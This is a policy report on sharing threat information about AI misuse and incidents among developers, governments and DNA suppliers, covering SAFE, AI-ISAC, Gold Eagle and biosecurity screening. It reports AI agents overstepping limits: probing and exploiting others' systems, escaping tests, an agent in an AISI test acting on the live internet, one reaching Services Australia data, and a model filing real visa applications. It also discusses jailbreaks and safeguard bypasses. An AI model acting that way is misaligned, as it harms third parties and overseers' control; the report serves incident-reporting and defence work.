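The Open Secure AI Alliance formed on 27 July, six days after OpenAI's disclosure, with roughly two dozen founding members led by Nvidia. By 4 August it had more than 120 members, and that day it published a draft for a Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Cisco, CrowdStrike, Hugging Face, Nvidia and Red Hat led the drafting, and one of these companies was a victim of the breach. The Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source software, runs the alliance and invited public comments on the draft.

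Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026) describes a proposal under which members would have to report an incident if an AI system entered or exploited somebody else's system without permission, breached confidential information, or kept probing a live target after its operator had begun to suspect that the activity was unauthorised. They would have to report it even if everyone had thought the target was a simulation, a rule that looks written with July's events in mind. Members would also keep the prompts, the record of the agent's steps, the tools it used and the permissions it held.

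The draft sets out a timetable:

- The member tells affected organisations as soon as possible. It has 72 hours to notify customers of a credible exposure of their data, according to Cybersecurity Dive.
- It sends SAFE a confidential first report within four business days.
- It publishes a preliminary factual report within 30 days, where security, the law and any investigation allow.
- It gives an update on repairs within 90 days.

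SAFE would therefore combine two activities that the Frontier Model Forum's brief separates. It would have defined events and deadlines, as is typical of incident reporting, but the reports would go to a private exchange that companies join by choice, for shared learning. The Forum had warned in May that deadlines lead to premature and unreliable reports when they assume that companies have finished analyzing the causes. SAFE's timetable partly avoids this problem because the first report is due early and the account of the repairs is due much later.

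Some near misses would be reportable too. For example, a company might notice that its coding agent tried an old password on a neighbouring firm's server, failed, and went back to its task. Nobody was harmed, so the company has no victim to notify and little reason to publish. But another company may be running the same agent where the old password still works. For this reason, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* that near misses would be the most valuable reports. He adds that the usual system for disclosing software flaws fits agents badly, because there may be no faulty code to patch and the behaviour may not recur in the same form.

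SAFE's analysts would look for failures that recur across companies and develop defences against them. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) foresees published tests, detection rules, machine-readable policies and recommended configurations. In the example of the old password, a test might put an agent where it could find a credential it has no permission to use, and record what it does. A detection rule might raise an alarm whenever an agent tries a credential that nobody gave it. Companies could use the test and the rule without knowing whose agent had misbehaved.

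The draft calls for independent governance, so that no single vendor or part of the industry controls the findings. Government agencies could attend only as observers. The Linux Foundation cites NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which takes voluntary, confidential reports, as a model. Justin Boitano, an Nvidia vice president, compared an agent's activity log to an aircraft's flight recorder. However, the draft offers no safe harbour, so a company that admits a breach gets no formal protection from the consequences. A week after publication, before any company had had to report anything, Nvidia's deputy security chief told Axios that there had been very little pushback.

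### Who has joined and what exists

Amazon and Microsoft belong to both the alliance and the Forum, and the alliance's members also include the French developer Mistral. Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI remained outside the alliance in October 2026, according to Tech.eu's *Nvidia defends open source AI alliance* (2026), although Google and OpenAI had signed the open letter that led to it. SAFE would therefore have no reports from OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose incidents prompted it, unless they chose to take part from outside the alliance.

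When journalists asked about OpenAI's absence, Mark Weatherford, Nvidia's head of cybersecurity policy, did not explain it directly but pointed to the hundreds of companies that the Linux Foundation was still vetting. He also conceded that some members would ask whether sharing was best for their own company. He said the alliance was formed partly because Nvidia wanted to get ahead of the debate in Washington about regulating open and closed models. The Open Secure AI Alliance's *AI security has to be built in the open* argues that open models spread competition to chips, applications and services, and Nvidia sells chips. The commercial interests behind this exchange differ from those behind the Forum's but are no weaker.

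Members have contributed working software. Amazon supplied a language for specifying what an agent may do, Microsoft added a toolkit for finding risks in AI systems, and Palo Alto Networks provided two tools for guarding and monitoring agents. The exchange itself is less advanced. In early September the alliance's website still presented SAFE as a draft open for comment, and there is no public sign that it has since received a report or issued a detection rule. The alliance is still growing. When the software company GitLab joined on 19 October, its *Building AI security in the open* (2026) covered sharing tools and practices but did not mention SAFE.

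### The two designs side by side

| | Forum's agreement | SAFE, as drafted |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | Six frontier AI developers | Developers, users of AI models, cloud and tool providers, researchers and infrastructure operators, with governments as observers |
| Subject matter | Jailbreaks and other flaws, threats to models, dangerous capabilities | Security incidents and near misses involving AI agents |
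| Obligation | Members share what they choose | Members must report defined events by set deadlines |
| Confidentiality | Material stays among members, for nine permitted uses | Reports reach the exchange in confidence, and a factual account may follow in public |
| Output | Jailbreak repositories, with guidance and test sets for dual-use prompts | Published tests, detection rules, policies and configurations |
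| State in October 2026 | In use, with no published figures | A proposal |

The designs would cover different events. A jailbreak that extracts biological advice is clearly covered by the Forum's agreement, but it would not count as a SAFE incident because no AI system has entered anyone's network or exposed anyone's data. The central case for SAFE is an agent that escapes from a test.

The 2025 espionage campaign, in which Claude broke into several organisations on its operators' orders, seems to fit both. The Forum's members could have used a description of the attackers, and the intrusions would count under SAFE's rules regardless of intent. Anthropic took about two months to publish its account. SAFE's rules would normally have required a member to publish a preliminary account within 30 days and to send the exchange a confidential report well before that.

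Neither design would do much about the man with the payment card. SAFE does not cover suspicious customers, the Forum's categories may not cover him, and no DNA supplier belongs to the Forum.

### Candour and coverage

The Forum is a small private group, and critics can point out that it excludes xAI, Mistral and every Chinese developer. A person whom all six members have refused can still try other models. A jailbreak that works on one model may also work on others, including those whose developers never receive the warning. The Forum replies that sharing depends on trust. Companies share less when they fear penalties, lawsuits or losses to a competitor, and a small group can bring together the teams that build the defences.

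Arithmetic supports the reply. Suppose each recipient of an alert has a 1% chance of leaking it, independently of the others. If one Forum member warns the other five, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%. If one member of a 120-member alliance warns the other 119, the chance is 1 − 0.99¹¹⁹, or about 70%. Few security teams would send a working jailbreak for biological advice to the larger group. The Forum has not published the figures that would show whether its members have actually been candid with each other.

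The arithmetic applies only if every member receives the raw alert, which SAFE's design avoids. Reports would go to the exchange, and most companies would see only the tests and rules that its analysts derived from them. The exchange could then have many members while few people read the reports, provided that members trust whoever runs it. The Forum could do something similar by keeping its jailbreaks among the six and giving other developers a filter or a test that reveals less. Its plan to distribute sensitive tools more widely is consistent with this approach.

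Only some alerts would help open-weight developers. Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot see their requests or close their accounts, so an alert about a suspicious user is no use for those copies. A warning about a jailbreak or a dangerous capability can help, but only before release, because the developer cannot recall the copies afterwards. The Forum does not exclude open-weight developers on principle, and its members Google, Meta and OpenAI have all released open-weight models.

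Sharing with foreign developers is harder. The Forum can hardly share its methods for detecting distillation with the companies that its members accuse of it. Even the alliance, which advocates openness, vets applicants, and Weatherford said that it might not want some companies or countries. But Chinese developers don't want to help someone make a pathogen any more than American ones do. The Forum could share warnings limited to biological jailbreaks with companies it would never admit as members, without revealing how anyone detects distillation.

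Alerts about people are the least suited to sharing within a small group. A developer can turn a jailbreak into a general test and give it to outsiders, but another company can find a customer from a payment card only by matching the card number itself. If the man with the payment card next goes to a developer outside the Forum, the six members must either send that developer the number or find a way to check it against the developer's records without sharing it.

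## Sharing between AI developers and governments

The US government has planned since July 2025 to open a centre to exchange threat information about AI, but it appears not to have done so. Meanwhile, it has set up a clearinghouse for software flaws and begun to demand reports when AI models cause harm. Developers and agencies still seem to have no regular channel for alerts about people who seek dangerous biological help from a model, although each has information the other needs.

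### What each side can see

An AI developer can see what people ask its models, including when a user rewords a question after a refusal, and can compare that user with millions of others. It usually knows little about the user's life outside the service. An intelligence agency may know that a trading company buys laboratory equipment for a foreign weapons programme, but it can't see what the company's staff ask an AI model unless the developer shares this or the agency gets a legal order. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) argues that developers need government intelligence to design safeguards against real threats, while agencies need fast, consistent and suitably sanitised reports of suspicious behaviour.

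Government information can be more informative than a second company's flag because it comes from a different kind of source. In the earlier example, a user flagged by one detector had odds of 0.009 of being malicious. Suppose an agency keeps a list on which malicious users are 1,000 times more likely to appear than innocent ones. If the flagged user is on it, the odds rise to 9, or a probability of 90%. This calculation fails if the agency listed him only because the developer had reported him. Government records can also clear people. A research funder may know that the man with the payment card holds a grant to study the pathogen he asked about, and the hub could then withdraw its alert.

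In biology, developers also need help deciding which questions are dangerous. Governments keep much of what they know about past weapons programmes secret. A filter designer might therefore treat two technical questions as equally worrying, when an official would know that one concerns a dead end and the other a problem that delayed a real programme. The official can't simply send the company a list of such problems, because the list would also help an attacker.

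The agency could get around this by running its secret questions through the filter on a secure computer. It would tell the developer only that, for example, 12 out of 200 had got past, most of them in one broad area. The developer would then know where to strengthen the filter without learning why that area is important. Hersman wants government and companies to run classified evaluations of models together, though she doesn't specify this method. She says the two sides already have routes for unclassified warnings about cyber attacks, which are common, but no established route for warnings about biological misuse.

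### The planned AI-ISAC and its namesake

President Donald Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for an AI-ISAC. It assigned the work to the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director. The centre was to promote the sharing of AI security threat information "across U.S. critical infrastructure sectors" (quoted in Cybersecurity Dive). It would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector.

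On 3 February 2026 Nick Andersen, a senior official at CISA, told reporters that the AI information-sharing centre was still "a pre-decisional memo", according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says*. This means the plan was a draft awaiting approval. Andersen said officials were considering several options and that he knew of no launch date. They had not decided how to divide leadership of the centre between government and industry.

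The AI-ISAC does not appear to have launched since then, so it was probably still a plan in early December 2026. On 3 December, members of the White House's AI task force met six large technology companies to discuss their voluntary safety commitments. Channel NewsAsia's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* lists the deadlines they set for auditors, board committees and internal controls, but none for an AI-ISAC. This is weak evidence on its own because the meeting was about a different agreement, but it fits the lack of any announcement since February.

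Andersen had attributed part of the delay to wanting to avoid duplicating what companies already did. CyberScoop reported his concern that a government body might run parallel to industry's efforts instead of working with them. He also hoped that a well-designed centre would leave companies with no reason to build a separate one later. Six months after he spoke, the Open Secure AI Alliance proposed SAFE, its own exchange for incidents involving AI agents. The government's caution may have caused the duplication Andersen feared, although the alliance was responding to the July breaches and might have acted anyway.

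A private body had already taken the name AI-ISAC. Its press release of 22 October 2025, *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center*, announced a centre at the offices of the International Association of Certified ISAOs in Florida. The release promised round-the-clock tools for exchanging intelligence about AI, cyber and physical threats, but named no AI developer as a member. It also advertised a launch webinar with two speakers who had worked for the Department of Homeland Security. This centre is not the one that the Action Plan ordered, but a developer that saw the launch notice could easily conclude that the government's centre had opened, given the name, the address at a NASA site and the former federal officials.

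### CISA's playbook and Gold Eagle

Companies could warn CISA about threats without an AI-ISAC. In January 2025 the agency published a playbook for sharing AI security information through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with companies and other governments. CISA says the guidance is for companies that develop, provide or adopt AI. It explains how to voluntarily report incidents and vulnerabilities involving AI systems, which protections apply to the information, and what CISA does after receiving it. A developer that finds stolen credentials in use on its servers can follow these steps. But the playbook deals with cybersecurity, so it offers little guidance on a customer who asks a model for help with a pathogen.

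The government announced a more ambitious arrangement on 14 July 2026, a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle that deals with the large number of software flaws AI models can now find. Gold (2026), in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse*, reports that AI and cybersecurity companies will use it alongside banks, utilities and other providers of essential services. Participation is voluntary. The Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon manage it, according to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*.

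Suppose two developers' models find the same flaw in a program that hospitals use, and both companies report it. Gold Eagle's software recognises the duplicate and helps officials confirm that the flaw is real. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* explains that if the report meets CISA's disclosure standards, CISA opens a case in VINCE, its existing platform for coordinating such work. The program's maker can then prepare a repair before attackers learn of the flaw. Government and industry engineers also decide which flaws to fix first. Without that ranking, a maintainer could face hundreds of reports and not know where to start.

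The White House has not named the participants. CNN reported that officials described them as open-source software partners and American infrastructure companies. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* reports that the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said the group includes developers of open-source AI models. Open-source software partners and AI model developers are different kinds of participants, and both may well belong. Volunteers maintain many open-source programs and need help fixing flaws, while companies such as Meta and Nvidia release open AI models and could supply the tools that find those flaws.

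Gold Eagle shows that the government can build a channel to AI companies quickly when the subject is narrow. Trump signed the order for it on 2 June, and the White House announced the clearinghouse six weeks later. It covers software flaws, which are also the easiest kind of information to share, because a flaw has a known owner who can repair it and a report about it need not accuse anyone. An alert about the man with the payment card would have to accuse someone, and it would concern a threat that has no known owner who can fix it.

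### Where a wider exchange might sit

The argument for a new AI-ISAC is that many sectors use the same AI models. If attackers find a way to make a popular model leak its users' data, a bank and a hospital that use the model are exposed on the same day, and one centre could warn both. The centre could also give companies a formal channel to government without putting officials in charge. The Space ISAC works this way, Visner (2026) told a House subcommittee in April. Companies and academic members lead it and provide most of its funds, and it has signed memorandums of understanding with several US agencies. It opened an operational watch centre in 2023 and uses the Traffic Light Protocol to control who sees its reports.

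IT-ISAC, the information technology sector's information-sharing centre, sees no need for a new body to handle AI threats. *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* argues that AI is one of many tools attackers use, and that nobody sets up a separate ISAC for phishing. IT-ISAC's members already discuss AI-related threats in dedicated forums, and other ISACs watch for them in their own sectors. The government can already send intelligence about these threats through existing routes. IT-ISAC has an interest in the outcome, since a new centre would compete with it for members and attention, but its point about existing routes is hard to answer, because a new organisation won't help if agencies are unwilling to release what they know.

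IT-ISAC's argument works best when an attacker uses AI against a company's network. The victim sees familiar signs, such as a malicious file or a strange login, and its sector's ISAC knows how to handle them. When someone extracts biological advice from a model, the evidence is in the developer's conversation logs, and banks and hospitals have nothing to compare with it. Existing ISACs would have to bring in the frontier developers and hire biologists to handle such a case. Cybersecurity Dive's *ISACs confront AI’s promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing* reports that the National Council of ISACs was considering a cross-sector working group on AI, but the group would discuss how ISACs can use AI responsibly.

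*AI Integrity* proposes building the AI-ISAC around national security agencies and AI developers, whom the planned version seems to leave out. It illustrates the need with an invented attack in 2028. Chinese intelligence officers steal passwords from an AI company, learn how it filters its training data, and fill public code repositories with material that will pass the filter. The company's coding agent then writes subtly flawed software for American customers, and researchers discover the problem only nine months after the agent's release.

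A two-way exchange could have interrupted this plot at several points. An agency that knew of the password thefts could have warned the company. The company could have told rivals, who might be training on the same code, which repositories looked suspicious. These warnings depend on direct contact between developers and intelligence agencies, which an exchange for banks and power companies would not provide. This is a strong argument for sharing intelligence about tampering with models, but it applies to biological misuse only if the centre also takes alerts about customers, which would raise harder questions about privacy.

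The government could also bring developers into threat intelligence sharing by changing their legal status. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) describes an August report that urges the government to recognise AI as its own sector, with CISA as the lead agency. Designation would give AI companies access to federal services and resources, and would remove the oddity of having an ISAC for a technology that belongs to no sector. It would not by itself create an exchange or determine what information is shared through it.

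Hersman proposes an AI Threat Fusion Center, where AI company staff with security clearances would work alongside government analysts. It would handle classified information and give priority to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The companies would learn enough about real weapons programmes to adjust their filters and tests, and the government would learn how hostile users interact with the models. She argues that existing bodies lack the legal authority, secure computers and cleared staff for this work, and that ISACs should continue to handle ordinary cyber incidents.

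The secrecy that makes such a centre useful would also limit it. Suppose a cleared employee learns that a certain laboratory technique matters more than the company had realised. She can't explain this to the engineer who maintains the filter unless he is cleared too, and many engineers at American AI companies are foreign citizens who would struggle to get clearance. The government would have to agree on an instruction she could safely pass on, such as to send all questions about a broader topic for human review. Even then, the engineer couldn't judge whether the extra refusals justified the burden on honest scientists. Regular contact with intelligence agencies might also alarm customers, and Hersman accepts that the centre would need strong protection for civil liberties.

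Under a June 2024 proposal called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities, a "finder", such as a developer or an outside researcher, would report a model's dangerous ability to a coordinator inside the US government. The coordinator would pass noteworthy reports to "defenders", the agencies and companies able to prepare for the risk, before the public heard of it. If a model was good at attacking power grids, for instance, grid operators would have time to use the same ability to find and repair their weaknesses. Agencies would form working groups, each with a lead for one type of risk. Gold Eagle now does something similar for individual software flaws, but it doesn't cover model abilities such as designing pathogens.

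The 2024 proposal also warned that reports could overwhelm the coordinator. If the law punishes companies for failing to report but defines a dangerous capability vaguely, they will report everything to protect themselves. They may also report too little if they fear that the law doesn't protect them when they share some findings. The proposal cited the CyberTipline, an American clearing house for reports of child sexual abuse material, which has had trouble managing the reports it receives. Alerts about users would add to the volume. The hypothetical detector described earlier flagged about 5,045 people, and an official who spent half an hour on each would need more than 2,500 hours, or well over a year of full-time work, to review one company's list once.

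These proposals could coexist because they would cover different information, but a company with an urgent warning might have to choose among several offices. A playbook from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cited by Hersman, would avoid this by naming a single federal point of contact for information about AI risk. That office could pass reports of software flaws to Gold Eagle and reports of suspected weapons programmes to cleared analysts.

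### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A dispute between Anthropic and the US government in June 2026 showed what can happen without a regular channel. According to Hersman, Anthropic had delayed releasing its model Mythos 5 because it judged the model highly capable at hacking, and had first given defenders controlled access through Project Glasswing. On 12 June the government forced Anthropic to take down Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards. Anthropic restored access on 30 June after reaching an agreement with the government.

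Anthropic disputed the decision and said that the trigger was a narrow jailbreak, which works only for certain requests, rather than a universal one, which defeats a model's safeguards on almost any subject. In effect, it argued that the government had shut down two whole models because of a limited fault. The government's reasoning is less well documented. Gold calls the measure an export control ban, which suggests concern about foreign access. Reuters reported that officials worried more generally that hostile actors could use such models against the software behind hospitals, banks and energy networks.

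Both sides could have been right about the facts. A jailbreak that works only for questions about one type of industrial controller is narrow, but it could be serious if a foreign military wants to attack that controller. Whether the suspension was reasonable would then depend on what the jailbreak unlocked, how easily others could find it and whether anyone hostile already had.

With a channel in place, the government could have sent Anthropic the jailbreak along with its evidence. Anthropic could have reproduced it, tried variations and reported which subjects it affected. Other members of the Frontier Model Forum could have tested it on their own models. The case for suspending only Anthropic's would have been weak if most of those models had failed in the same way, and stronger if none had. The two sides could also have agreed beforehand how long a company has to fix a fault of a given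 severity and when it must withdraw a model while it does so. Hersman compares what happened instead to a pickup game in which the players made up the rules as they went.

An AI-ISAC could have handled the jailbreak and the test results. But if officials had acted on classified intelligence about a group using the jailbreak, only people with clearances could have discussed it, and Hersman's centre would have been more useful. Nothing public shows whether such intelligence existed.

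No channel would have settled how much risk the public should accept or whether the government was treating Anthropic fairly. Hersman describes the government's approach as seemingly punitive and arbitrary, and says trust between the two sides was low afterwards. The episode may also discourage sharing, because a company that volunteers news of a jailbreak could lose access to its own product for 18 days while a rival that stays silent about the same fault keeps selling. The agreed rules would have to protect companies that come forward, or companies might share very little through the channel.

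### From voluntary sharing to required reports

In the autumn the government turned to incident reporting. On 4 October Trump announced a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The Super Intelligence Force, named after the administration's preferred term for AI, has 120 days to make recommendations, or until about the start of February 2027. It is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to the Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The list does not include DNA suppliers, although Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that the group will examine biosecurity.

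Its first case came within days. Anthropic had been testing whether a model could complete a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted that instead. It filed 20 incomplete visa applications, one in May and 19 in August, and officials processed none of them. Anthropic told the department on 8 October. The task force then declared that, as a matter of national security, AI companies had to disclose such incidents and repair the harm, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The task force mentioned no penalties for companies that fail to do so.

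No law seems to have backed the demand. Clayton said on 17 October that companies were responsible for what their products did, but MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* reports that the task force was still considering mandatory rules then. It had asked Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, to design a process for companies to report breaches and other incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, reports that the day after Michael was given this task, three agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents. UA.News' *Trump group discusses reporting AI-powered cyberattacks* reports that in November Michael described progress on national standards that would also cover sharing cybersecurity information.

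CISA was one of the three agencies, yet it has had no visible role in the task force. Experts told Geller (2026), in *As the White House touts its AI task force*, that the task force could have trouble dealing with infrastructure operators without CISA. CISA also runs VINCE and helps manage Gold Eagle, so a reporting system built without it might duplicate its work. But CISA was short of staff and trying to hire in February, and its new advisory council for infrastructure companies lacks the liability protection that the old one gave participants.

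Hoefer argues that AI harms are easier to deal with when everyone works from the same factual record, and the quarrel over Fable 5 supports his argument. But reports made after an incident would do little about a customer whose purpose is still unclear. Under its reported charter, the task force is to consider a further step, which is whether companies should have to tell the government about attempts to bypass their safeguards, even unsuccessful ones. Taken literally, such a rule would have required thousands of reports on the attempt to extract Claude's hidden reasoning. A sensible rule would require one report on that campaign and exclude curious users who try a known trick once and give up.

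### Channels outside the United States

Britain's main link to the developers is the AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models for dangerous abilities before the public gets access. These tests show the government what a model can do, but not who misuses it after release. *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, a commentary in the Slovenian newspaper Delo, puts AISI's budget at almost $90 million a year, compared with $15 million for its American counterpart, CAISI.

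AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking test that the institute ran 122 times in the summer of 2026. In ten of the runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action on the live internet against real people or organisations. AISI's security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July, contained the problem within about an hour of discovering it, and published an account on 4 August. This was much faster than most companies have disclosed their incidents, and the account gives other testers a specific failure to check for.

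Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The article gives other developers no right to see these reports, but the office could use them to warn those developers.

In 2026, the Australian government relied on a foreign company to decide when to report an AI incident. In June, an OpenAI agent gained access to data from Services Australia, a government agency, and to three other systems. OpenAI learned of this in August and told the government in mid-September, according to UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, which summarises a report in The Guardian. The prime minister called the effect on privacy minor, but his government accepted all 18 recommendations of an urgent review, including one to consider compulsory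 reporting within set deadlines, and promised a new safety regulator.

At their summit in September 2026, the United States and China agreed to create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The commentary in Delo treats the channel's use as still hypothetical and argues that neither government gets enough information from its own companies to supply it. No US federal law requires developers to report incidents or dangerous capabilities. China's government has much more power over its companies, but it splits AI oversight among several agencies, some of which lack technical skill. Many of China's best experts work at private institutes that can't demand access to a company's models or logs.

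The two governments expected to hold their next talks on AI safety in November. Even if they have begun to use the channel, it covers incidents between states, so a warning about a customer who had moved from an American AI service to a Chinese one would need a different route. A possible model is the Space ISAC, which has agreements with NATO and with authorities in eight places outside the United States, including Germany, Israel and Taiwan, but all of them are American allies or partners.

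## Sharing between DNA suppliers, and between them and AI developers

DNA suppliers can refuse to sell the physical material to a customer they suspect, while AI developers can refuse to answer his questions. Suppliers have had a common protocol for screening orders since 2009, and an American policy issued in November 2026 will require many of them to report suspicious orders to the authorities. But suppliers appear to have no regular way to warn one another about a customer or to exchange alerts with AI developers.

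### How a supplier screens an order

Suppliers can deliver short pieces of DNA within 24 hours in many parts of the world and gene-length pieces in about a week, according to *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Ecosystem* (2025). The Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC) based the report on workshops with suppliers, software makers, researchers and officials. Suppliers that screen orders check both the sequence and the customer before shipping.

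Software compares the sequence with a database. Under the US government's 2024 framework, a sequence was of concern if its best match came from an organism or toxin that federal rules regulate. This test is simple, but it can flag the many harmless genes in a regulated bacterium and can miss hazardous sequences from unregulated organisms. A test based on what a sequence does would be more accurate but much harder to standardise.

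Suppliers use different databases, so one may flag an order that another passes. A common database would probably make their decisions more consistent, but someone would have to choose its contents, pay for it and maintain it. Workshop participants disagreed about who should have access, since a list of newly recognised dangers could help an attacker as well as a supplier.

For the check on the customer, Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, identify five practices on which national and international guidance agreed in 2024 and 2025:

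- Suppliers screen in tiers, with stricter checks on orders that contain a sequence of concern.
- They verify the identity of every customer.
- If the order contains a sequence of concern, they also verify the customer's legitimacy, for example by confirming that he works at a real research institution.
- For the same orders, they verify that he has a legitimate use for the sequence.
- They look along the supply chain, because a reseller may place the order or several parties may pass the product on.

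Identity is the easiest of these to automate. A supplier can send a code to the customer's phone and compare the delivery address with the address of the customer's institution. The man with the payment card could prove his name in a minute, but a reviewer would need much longer to find out whether his new laboratory has trained staff and a reason to work with the pathogen. EBRC reports that the evidence customers offer varies greatly in quality, and suggests that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, might base the evidence required on how dangerous the sequence is. A supplier should decline an order for a sequence of concern if it can't verify the customer's legitimacy.

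Outsiders have had no reliable way to tell which suppliers follow these practices. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* notes that there is no agreed method of verifying a supplier's screening, and that companies that screen may lose customers to rivals that ask fewer questions and ship faster. *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* reports that MIT researchers demonstrated in 2024 how easily someone could order gene fragments of the 1918 pandemic influenza virus. Suppliers that don't screen orders would have little to contribute to an exchange of alerts.

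### What happens to a refused order

A customer refused by one DNA supplier can try another. The second supplier has no reason to treat them differently from any other new customer unless someone has told it about the refusal.

Before the 2024 framework, the main US guidance came from the federal health department, in its *Screening Framework Guidance for Providers and Users of Synthetic Nucleic Acids* (2023). It suggested that suppliers decline orders that raised concerns and report them to the FBI, but no law required them to do anything, according to *Gene Synthesis Screening* (2024) by the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, which advises Congress. Reports went to the weapons of mass destruction coordinators in the FBI's field offices. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* called on governments to designate a body for such reports and establish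 a procedure.

*Screening State of Play* found that many of those interviewed were unaware of formal procedures for reporting to law enforcement. The researchers had sent interview requests to 56 suppliers and others in the field, including makers of screening software and of benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA in the customer's own laboratory. They found their contacts partly through the industry's biosecurity consortium, and companies that agree to discuss screening probably pay more attention to it than most, so unawareness may have been more common in the industry as a whole. The study does not show that any company failed to report a real threat, because a worried manager can telephone the FBI without knowing the formal procedure.

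Some customers cancel doubtful orders before the supplier refuses them. The man with the payment card, for example, may cancel if the supplier asks for proof of his laboratory's work. A rule about refused orders would not cover his order, though cancelling when asked for proof is more suspicious than many of the mistakes that lead to refusals. Carter and colleagues found that suppliers are still unsure how much checking is enough and how to decide.

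### Why one supplier can't reliably detect a split order

When a customer splits an order between suppliers, the evidence is in how the parts fit together, but each supplier sees only its own part. That part may look harmless by itself or occur in many ordinary organisms. Better software at one company can't solve this, because the missing information is in another company's records.

A cautious supplier could try to compensate by investigating every order that even faintly resembles something dangerous. If it received 10,000 orders a day and 1% of them met that standard, reviewing those 100 orders at half an hour each would take 50 hours of work a day, and nearly all of the customers would be honest. The reviewers still wouldn't know what a customer had ordered elsewhere, since a malicious one would lie if asked.

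Suppliers could pool their orders, but comparing sequences alone would mislead them. Suppose twenty laboratories are developing vaccines against the same virus and each orders a different fragment of it. Together the fragments might cover most of the virus, just as they would if one customer had split an order among several suppliers. To tell the two cases apart, suppliers would also have to compare some information about their customers. Cryptographic matching can hide most of this information from the other participants.

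Screening companies may be better placed than suppliers to detect split orders. A firm that screens for ten suppliers could in principle compare orders across all ten. But its contracts may forbid this, and a supplier that runs the software on its own computers may not send the firm any order data. *Securing Commercial Nucleic Acid Synthesis*, a set of recommendations for the industry, considers both suppliers and third parties for this role.

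The open letter that GEN published in June 2026 asked suppliers to keep order and sequence data so that investigators could trace a threat to its source, even when no single sequence would raise concern. The letter also argued that customers who know their orders are traceable are less likely to misuse them. Investigators who had a suspect's name could reconstruct a split order from several companies' records, but the suspect might already have the DNA by then.

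### What the consortium and the Bioeconomy ISAC share

Five major suppliers founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and wrote a common screening protocol, which they updated in 2017. By 2022 the consortium had 23 members, according to EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022). Before joining, a company had to show that it could screen orders, but the consortium did not require it to repeat the test later. Members promise to follow the protocol when they screen customers and sequences, keep records, and refuse or report orders.

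The members thus share a method, which each applies to its own customers. There is no public sign that they exchange live alerts about customers through the consortium. Biosecurity staff at different suppliers may well warn one another informally, but suppliers outside their circle would not get these warnings, and customers would have no way to correct mistaken ones.

The Bioeconomy ISAC serves the biotechnology industry and deals mainly with attacks on its members' own systems, such as malware in a vaccine factory. It too has given no public sign of exchanging live alerts about people who order DNA. A supplier could belong to both bodies, learning about screening from one and network security from the other, and still receive no warning about a suspicious customer.

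Two bills from September 2026 could give the ISAC a clearer place in government planning, but they concern attacks on biotechnology companies and their data, and wouldn't turn it into an exchange for information about customers. The Protecting Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure Act (H.R. 10569 and S. 5502) would give the Department of Homeland Security 45 days to develop and execute a work plan for protecting the industry within the existing infrastructure sectors. According to the National Law Review, the plan would identify the industry's stakeholders, including information sharing and analysis organisations, and ensure they were represented on the councils that coordinate each sector. The second bill (H.R. 10568 and S. 5522) would have CISA oversee the security of genetic data. On 15 November, Legal 500's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology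 And Biomanufacturing As Critical Infrastructure* (2026) still described both bills only as introduced.

*Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* proposes an information-sharing network with a safe harbour, which is closer to what suppliers lack. A safe harbour is a legal rule that protects those who share in a prescribed way from certain liabilities. The network would also let companies and officials try out screening policies before they become binding. For instance, suppliers could test how many orders a stricter definition would flag and compare their decisions on the same difficult cases. These exercises might be a good way to begin, since suppliers could use invented customers and share results without accusing anyone.

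### The weakness in screening software

The industry's best-documented exchange concerned a flaw in its screening software. Researchers at Microsoft found that the software missed some protein sequences from AI design tools. They told screening companies and suppliers in confidence, and the screening companies repaired their software before the study appeared in *Science* in October 2025. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that the tests took place only on computers, and the researchers did not show that the designs would be dangerous.

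Other scientists needed the data to check the published work, but the same data could help someone evade a system that had not received the repair. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, therefore manages access. It considers who applicants are and what they intend to do with the data, so Microsoft does not have to decide who may check its work.

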